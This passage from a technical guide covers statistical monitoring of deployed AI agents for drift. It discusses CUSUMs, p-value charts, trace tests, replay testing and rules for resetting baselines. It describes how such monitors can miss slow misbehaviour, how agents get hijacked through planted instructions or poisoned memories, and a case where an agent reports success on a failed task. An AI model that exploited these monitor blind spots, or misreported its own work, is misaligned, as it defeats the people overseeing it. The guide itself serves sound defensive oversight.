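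Tveten and Stakkeland tried adapting the reference continuously and adapting it on demand, only after a test finds a lasting shift. Their test divides the total error since a possible change by the square root of the time elapsed, so a small error can count as much as a large one if it lasts longer. The operator chooses which starting dates the test considers. If they are all far enough back, the monitor can treat a long-lasting shift as drift and still raise an alarm for a fault that develops within hours. This suits motors whose faults are sudden, but an agent that gradually starts to misbehave would look like harmless drift, so a person should approve any change to its reference.

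### Skewed and rare counts

The run lengths above assume normally distributed counts. For a skewed series, one alternative is to replace each count with a p-value based on its rank. With n reference days,

p = (1 + number of reference days with a count at least as high as today's) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is no more than a chosen level α. The data don't have to follow a bell curve, but the method needs many reference days. With 28, the smallest possible p-value is 1/29, or 3.4%, so even a day with 10,000 lookups can't trigger an alarm at α = 0.7%. An alarm at that level requires at least 142 reference days.

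*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proves limits on how often such charts can raise false alarms. If each p-value stays valid whatever happened on earlier days, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α, or 143 days at α = 0.7%. With no assumption about how the days depend on one another, the average is at least half that plus half a day, or about 72 days. As with boxplot fences, an unusually calm reference period can still cause many more false alarms.

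A p-value chart tests each day separately, so on its own it is no better at detecting drift than a fixed fence. An EWMA of the p-values combines evidence across days, but Nguyen and Wang point out that it isn't generally a valid p-value. One of their corrections, for λ up to 0.5, doubles the average. The result is valid under any dependence but too conservative to detect small changes. After a shift of one standard deviation, for example, p-values for high counts average 0.24, which doubles to 0.48, far too high to trigger an alarm. Nguyen and Wang also give versions that put more weight on small p-values.

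A more sensitive option is to convert each p-value into the z-score with the same upper-tail probability under a normal distribution, and feed that into a CUSUM. With 28 reference days, the highest possible z-score is 1.8, so one extreme day can't dominate the total. The operator should set a matching floor at −1.8. The usual CUSUM thresholds are then only approximate, so it is best to set the threshold by simulating the chart on the agent's past data.

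For rare actions, Bourazas gives a CUSUM that works directly on Poisson counts:

C = max(0, C + today's count − a)

a = (new mean − old mean) / (ln new mean − ln old mean)

Suppose the support agent normally sends an average of 0.25 messages a day to outside addresses, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 0.5. The allowance a is then 0.36. A day with no such messages lowers the total by 0.36, and a day with one raises it by 0.64. At the old rate the total tends to fall by 0.11 a day, and at the new rate it tends to grow by 0.14. Because the counts are whole numbers, only certain false-alarm rates are possible.

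### Drift detectors from machine learning

Machine learning has its own drift detectors, many of which use these same methods. They usually track a classifier's error rate and trigger retraining when it rises. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) tested 15 methods on six artificial data streams and two real ones. On gradual drift, with a decision tree as the classifier, five detectors based on control charts had average AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.60, and six that compare windows of data had 0.59 to 0.60. A forest of decision trees that keeps replacing its weaker trees reached 0.94.

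These scores don't show which detector to use on an agent's log, because they measure how well the classifier predicted after retraining, not how long each detector took to raise an alarm. A method can score very well by adapting to every change without reporting it, but a monitor has to report the change. The detectors also need a record of whether each prediction was right, and a daily count of lookups has no right answer to compare with. The gradual change in these tests was a switch from one pattern to another through a mixture of the two over 1,000 samples, rather than a steady climb.

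### Comparing whole traces

None of these charts can detect a change in the order of an agent's actions if the counts stay the same. To detect such a change, the operator can compare traces, the sequences of actions the agent took on individual tickets. Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, developed a method of this kind for business processes such as loan applications. It counts how often each sequence occurs in a recent window of traces and in an older one, then compares the counts with a chi-square test.

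Suppose the support agent should check a customer's identity before opening a record. In 200 older tickets it opened the record first 10 times, and in 200 recent ones it did so 30 times. If the two windows came from the same behaviour, the best estimate would be 20 in each. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all four cells of the table:

10²/20 + 10²/20 + 10²/180 + 10²/180 = 11.1

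The limit at the 5% level is 3.84, so the change is significant even though the agent made the same number of calls in both windows. The same test works for the mix of actions, such as the shares of lookups that return order histories and payment details. The test does not measure volume, so the operator still needs the daily counts.

Maaradji and colleagues treat two actions as simultaneous if they appear in both orders in the log, so that harmless reordering doesn't look like drift. The support agent's two actions would count as simultaneous, because the agent sometimes opens the record first. An operator who cares about that order has to keep the raw sequences.

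The method repeats the test after every new trace, which would produce many chance alarms at the 5% level, so it reports a change only if the result stays significant for a number of tests in a row. On 72 artificial logs, requiring a run of significant results about a third as long as the window gave the best balance between missed changes and false alarms. The method also enlarges the windows when the traces become more varied.

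Comparing two neighbouring windows can miss gradual change, just as a moving fence can. Suppose the agent handles 200 tickets a week, and the share of tickets on which it opens the record first starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a week. The first two weeks then have 10 and 12 such tickets, which gives a chi-square value of about 0.2. Later neighbouring weeks are no easier to tell apart. If the operator instead compares each week with the first, the chi-square value exceeds the test's limit after about six weeks, when the share reaches 11%. Both calculations ignore chance variation.

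Maaradji and colleagues detect gradual drift by looking for two sudden changes and testing whether the traces between them are a mixture of those before the first change and those after the second. This can describe a transition once it is over, but only if its start and end are detectable. They also report that an earlier method, which leaves a gap between its two windows, mistook sudden changes for gradual ones.

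Comparing whole traces works well for agents with a small set of routines. A coding agent may hardly ever repeat a sequence exactly, so the table would consist almost entirely of ones and zeros, which makes a chi-square test unreliable. For highly variable processes, Maaradji and colleagues developed a separate method that compares relations between pairs of actions, such as whether one comes before the other. An operator can do the same by choosing a few pairs whose order matters and tracking the daily share of tickets on which the agent gets each pair's order wrong. A CUSUM with a fixed reference can then monitor each share for slow change.

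## Testing the monitor, investigating alarms and resetting the baseline

Real logs may not fit the assumptions behind the detection rates calculated so far, so an operator should test the monitor on past logs before relying on it. The operator also needs a plan for responding to alarms and a rule for when the agent's new behaviour can become the baseline.

### Replaying past logs

In a replay, the operator runs the monitor over a past period one day at a time, using only the data available on that day. If someone has reviewed the period and found no change in the agent, every flag is a false alarm. The operator should choose the multiplier on one stretch of the log and test it on another, because a multiplier tuned to avoid flags in one month will look better on that month than on the next.

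One agent's history is usually too short to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. With 100 days of counts and a 28-day window, only 72 days are left to test. Even if the monitor flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4% (calculated, at 95% confidence), which is more than one false alarm a month. Pooling the replays of several similar agents gives a better estimate.

To measure detection, the operator adds changes of known size to the same past counts: a one-day spike, a lasting jump, and a steady rise. The operator repeats each test with many starting dates and records how often the monitor detects the change and how long it takes.

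These tests can easily overstate how well a moving fence detects a rise. If the tester adds the rise only to the days being checked and computes the fences from the original counts, the moving fence behaves like a fixed one. The added lookups have to go into the series before the fences are computed, so that they enter the window as they would in real use. Counting any flag during a slow rise as a detection also overstates performance. At a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, an unchanged agent has roughly a 70% chance of at least one flag in eight weeks (calculated), so the monitor would seem to catch most eight-week rises by chance. Running the same dates with and without the added change reveals this.

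Test results also depend on when the change begins. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) warn in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that some methods do well when a change begins as soon as monitoring starts but poorly when it begins later. They also note that the average run length is most useful for a process that stops at the first alarm. Agents usually keep working after an alarm, so it helps to report the share of changes detected and the average delay in trials that had no false alarm before the change.

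The next table shows such tests applied to the standard example, with a 28-day moving window and k = 1.5. The pass marks are only examples, and the results are calculated.

| Added change | Pass mark | Moving fence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At most one false alarm a month | One every six weeks or so | Pass |
| 20 extra lookups on one day | Flags that day in 80% of trials | 87% | Pass |
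| 20 extra lookups every day | Flags one of the first three days in 90% of trials | About 98% | Pass |
| The same jump, in its fourth week | Flags at least half the days | Almost none | Fail |
| One more lookup each day for eight weeks | Flags at least half the days in the last two weeks | About 2% | Fail |

Fences calculated from a very long history and then kept fixed would pass all five tests. If a moving fence fails the last two tests, an operator can keep it for detecting sudden events and add a fixed fence or a CUSUM.

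The tests should include an agent that stops working. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which runs agents over weeks of replayed events, describes an agent that was supposed to deliver a daily digest. It worked normally for a week, did nothing for three weeks, then tried to deliver everything it had missed on the last day. If the support agent stopped making lookups, the moving fence would flag the zeros for the first seven days and treat them as normal from about the eighth (calculated).

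### Accuracy when real problems are rare

Accuracy, the share of days that a monitor classifies correctly, is a poor measure when nearly every day is normal. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 agent-days, and on ten of them an agent made 20 extra lookups. A monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, even though it misses all ten bad days. Tukey's fences, computed from very long histories, would catch about nine of the ten but raise about 70 false alarms, so their accuracy would be lower, at 99.3%.

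A better question is what share of the alarms are real. This share is the precision:

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of days with a real problem, d the chance of detecting one and f the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.007), or about 11%. With only 28 days of history per agent, it drops to about 4%. Raising k to 2.2 with very long histories would lift it to 70%, but the monitor would then catch only six of the ten bad days (all calculated).

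In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found the same problem in much more elaborate monitors. These detectors check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that somebody has hijacked it by planting instructions in what it reads. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, but real attacks are likely to be much rarer.

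One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If half of all sessions were attacks, its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be about 80% (calculated from its published error rates). At an attack rate of 2%, precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one, and at 0.1% it was 0.4%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. An operator who tests only on weeks when few harmless sessions resemble attacks will therefore underestimate the false alarms in weeks when many do.

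Unfamiliar tools caused a different failure. When every tool name was known, a detector that read the sequence of calls had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.830 for a simple detector that ignored tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the names, the sequence detector's AUROC fell to 0.674 and it raised false alarms on 74% of harmless sessions, while the simple detector's results didn't change. Training the sequence detector with some names hidden prevented most of the damage. Daily counts have a cruder form of this weakness. If an operator counts calls to one lookup tool and a developer adds a second, the count will miss every call to the new tool. Operators can test for this quickly by renaming a tool in a replayed log.

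After training on one set of synthetic sessions, none of the detectors could rank recorded sessions from another benchmark better than chance. When trained on that second benchmark, the same designs reached AUROCs from 0.74 to almost 1. Each benchmark contained telltale wording, so a high score may partly have reflected how its makers produced the data. A monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request reached 0.93 without training on either set. But when it used an open model, more than 90% of its alarms would have been false at a 2% attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

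### Finding what changed

After an alarm, the operator should check the logging first, then the workload, the tools, the model and its instructions, and the agent's memory. Logging and workload are the easiest to check, and a logging fault would make the later comparisons meaningless. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend writing down in advance how to respond to an alarm. The response could range from closer monitoring to stopping the process.

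A second record can reveal a logging change. If the agent's own log has gone from 40 lookups to 80 but the database's access log still has 40, the agent is probably behaving as before.

A change in measurement can also hide a real change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 job interviews conducted by a deployed agent and scored by human reviewers between March and August 2026. Two reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on batches they both scored. When the stricter one joined in May, the raw scores levelled off, although the agent was improving. Zhang and Esposito could correct for the stricter scoring because the two reviewers' batches overlapped. An operator replacing a logging tool can make the same kind of correction by running the old and new tools side by side for a couple of weeks.

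If the logging is sound, the next step is to check the number and mix of tickets. If lookups per ticket have stayed steady for each kind of ticket, a change in workload explains the alarm.

Changes in tools or in the agent's surroundings may cause a temporary rise in rounds of tool calls. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments that changed partway through. The agents averaged 10.7 rounds per task before a change and 12.7 on the first affected task. By the fourth, the average had fallen to 11.2. If flags stop after a few tasks, the agent may therefore have adjusted to something new.

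Some tool changes don't affect the count. In an example from *Experience Rot* (2026), an agent schedules an event and correctly lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The field's name then changes to "guests" in the tool's definition. The agent repeats its old call, the service accepts it and saves an event without participants, and the agent reports success to the user. An agent that had never done the earlier task reads the new definition and succeeds. Rerunning the failed task with an empty memory is therefore a useful test, because success points to an outdated habit rather than a broken tool.

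The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can cause what looks like slow drift. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of one coding agent's harness on the same 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tool calls and tokens as earlier ones but didn't solve significantly more tasks. Users tend to blame the model for such changes. The five harness projects in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so an operator needs to log both the model's name and the harness version with every session.

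An unchanged model name doesn't prove that the model stayed the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes undisclosed changes that can alter a system's behaviour, including changes to safety filters or request-routing rules that leave the model itself untouched. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an identical experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but this is one case and the provider hasn't confirmed an update.

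To check for this, an operator can run a fixed set of test tasks every week. The operator should also run the set twice on the same day, because a model can give different answers to the same task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same model version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. A difference of that size from one week to the next is not evidence of an update.

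Deliberately switching models can also change a count for a harmless reason. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made similar numbers of calls to their current environment, about 13 or 14 per task. But GPT-5.5 also looked up its own past records 6.4 times per task, compared with 0.14 for GPT-5.4. An operator who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would see total calls rise by nearly half (calculated), almost entirely because of these lookups.

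The cause of a decline is much harder to identify when several changes overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why its coding agent seemed to get worse in March and April 2026. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that kept deleting earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction on April 16 to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, uneven decline. At first the company had trouble distinguishing users' complaints from ordinary variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. It eventually removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, which showed that the April line had caused a 3% drop.

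An operator facing a similar decline can split the series by software version and session type, which may turn one slow slope into several clear steps. This works only if somebody made the changes at different times and recorded them. *OpenLife* (2026) reports that six long-running agents began posting far more messages on their own initiative after researchers reworded the instructions that told the agents what they were. The researchers had made other changes during the run, so they couldn't cleanly separate the effect of the new wording.

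The last thing to check is the agent's memory. Reading the memories may not be enough. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. To find the harmful memory, Pan and colleagues return to the moment before the agent acts, neutralise one memory, let the agent continue, and compare the results. They repeat each comparison and take a majority vote, because an agent can act differently by chance. With five memories, this takes five extra replays for each action, which is too slow for live use but reasonable for an investigation. The operator should run the replays in a test environment so that the agent doesn't pay or message anyone for real.

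### Comparing agents that share a model

If many agents changed on the same day, the cause is probably something they share. Commercial tools can compare peers too. New Relic's *Outlier detection* describes one that lets the customer set up separate groups, for example by region or application.

To look for a shared cause, the operator can average the agents' distances from their own baselines, measured in standard deviations. This average can reveal a model update that no single agent's fences would. Suppose an update raises the lookups of 20 independent agents by one standard deviation each. Only about one agent would exceed its upper fence that day. But the average of the 20 distances normally has a standard deviation of only 0.22 (1/√20), so an average of 1 would be more than four times that.

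Agents that share a model often share a logging tool and a holiday calendar too, so the operator should separate these possible causes by comparing groups that overlap only in part. If measurements changed for agents on one model, regardless of their tools, but not for agents on other models, the model is the most likely cause. If measurements changed only for agents that use one customer database, and those agents run on several models, the most likely cause is the database. If only one agent's measurements changed, the operator should first check its instructions, memory and customers.

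### Drift without a recorded change

Sometimes none of these checks finds a cause. The best-known argument that agents drift by themselves comes from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, which proposes an "Agent Stability Index" for groups of agents that work together. The index combines twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
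| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, values passed to tools |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed per handoff, keeping to roles |
| Boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new types of error, human interventions |

Rath uses each workflow's first 20 interactions as a fixed baseline and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows of 50 interactions. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Workflows that had drifted completed 50.6% of tasks successfully, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed human intervention about three times as often.

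Those results come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents. They show what would happen if agents behaved as the simulation assumes, and the paper's small p-values are not evidence that agents do. The limitations section is confusing because it mentions data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, as if Rath had observed real systems. The rise in human interventions also follows partly from how drift is defined, because interventions are one of the twelve measures in the definition.

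The fixed baseline is a good choice, but the index could miss large changes. If an agent began using completely different tools and nothing else changed, the index would fall only from 1 to about 0.92. At least three of the twelve measures would have to fall to zero before a perfectly stable system reached the alarm level (calculated). Tracking the most worrying actions as separate series avoids this problem.

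Evidence from real agents over several months is still scarce. Some of the better evidence comes from Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent. After correction for the reviewers, its reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations in about five months, and support tickets about interviews fell by roughly 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Its reliability also changed noticeably between the three recorded software releases. Zhang and Esposito can't say why, but possible reasons include settings outside the code repository, changes by the model's vendor and a different mix of candidates.

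They also used placebo dates, a check any operator can copy. On three dates, the vendor launched new models but the agent kept its existing versions. If a series moves as much around placebo dates as it does around a suspected cause, the timing is weak evidence for that cause.

### Deciding when to reset the baseline

After a harmless change, the old fences may flag almost every day, and the operator will want new ones. Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, passes on four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical. Is the behaviour distinctly different from before? Is the reason known? Is the new behaviour desirable? Is it expected to continue? Wheeler would compute new limits only if all four answers are yes. If the reason is unknown, the operator should keep looking for it.

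iSixSigma, a website about quality control, agrees that there should be no new limits while the cause is unknown, but it allows them when a process has got worse and nobody can remove the cause. That may be sensible for a worn machine. It's riskier for an agent that reads records it doesn't need, because the new fences would make the excess look normal. If the developers can't fix the agent, the operator can restrict its access instead and leave the baseline alone.

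Someone other than the developer whose change set off the alarm should approve a reset, ideally whoever is responsible for the customers' data. The agent should not be able to edit its own baseline. The reset request should give the cause, the evidence for it, a sample of log entries from before and after, and the old and new fences. Rolling out changes gradually provides better evidence, because agents still on the old version show what would have happened without the change. After its problems in the spring, Anthropic said it would do this more often.

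Resetting the baseline requires new data. Wheeler says control limits begin to settle with 15 to 20 values and there's little point in revising them after 50, but boxplot fences need more data than that. If a process has moved but varies as much as before, Wheeler suggests combining the new average with the old measure of spread. The boxplot equivalent is to centre the fences on the new median and keep the old IQR. With 14 days at the new level and an old IQR from a long history, this gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.1% at k = 1.5, compared with about 4.4% when the median and IQR both come from those 14 days (calculated). Busier agents often vary more, so the operator should check that the spread hasn't changed.

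### Keeping the old reference

Even when each reset is made carefully, the changes they accept can accumulate. Suppose the support agent's lookups rise by 20% three times, and each time somebody finds a plausible reason and approves a new baseline. The noise stays at 5 lookups throughout.

| Baseline | Average lookups | Change from the last baseline | Change from the original | Fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
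| Original | 40 | | | 26.5 and 53.5 |
| First reset | 48 | +20% | +20% | 34.5 and 61.5 |
| Second reset | 57.6 | +20% | +44% | 44.1 and 71.1 |
| Third reset | 69.1 | +20% | +73% | 55.6 and 82.6 |

No single request was for more than a 20% increase, but 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73, so the agent now makes 73% more lookups than at the start. If it returned to its original 40 a day, the monitor would flag that as unusually low. The three resets moved the baseline up with the agent's behavior, as a moving fence does every day.

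Medical regulators know this problem as "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps submitting updates to a diagnostic program. Each update was 2.5 percentage points worse on one of two accuracy measures and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which one got worse. Every two consecutive updates therefore made both measures 1.25 points worse (calculated). The program deteriorated steadily under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version. Policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

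Comparing an agent only with its original baseline isn't enough either, because this can hide a rise that undoes an earlier improvement. A similar problem arose in another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, where the program improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. The policy that used only the first version as its reference did worst there, because it let the program lose its gains.

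An operator should therefore keep every approved baseline and show the change from each on every reset request. There should also be a limit on the total change. For example, if any rise of more than 30% above the lowest approved baseline requires a full review, the first reset in the table goes through, but the second, at 44%, needs the review. Comparing lookups per ticket keeps ordinary customer growth from counting toward the limit. The old fences don't have to trigger daily alarms, as long as somebody sees the comparison regularly.

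Baselines also need checking when nobody has asked for a reset. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend regularly comparing recent days that raised no alarm with the data behind the original limits, and changing the limits only if the difference matters in practice. They don't specify how often. For the interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old evaluation was as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software release. The estimate is imprecise and rests on a few sudden movements in one agent, but a monthly review is a reasonable starting point. In their model, the best interval between reviews is inversely proportional to the square root of the drift's weekly variance, so an agent with four times the variance needs reviewing twice as often.
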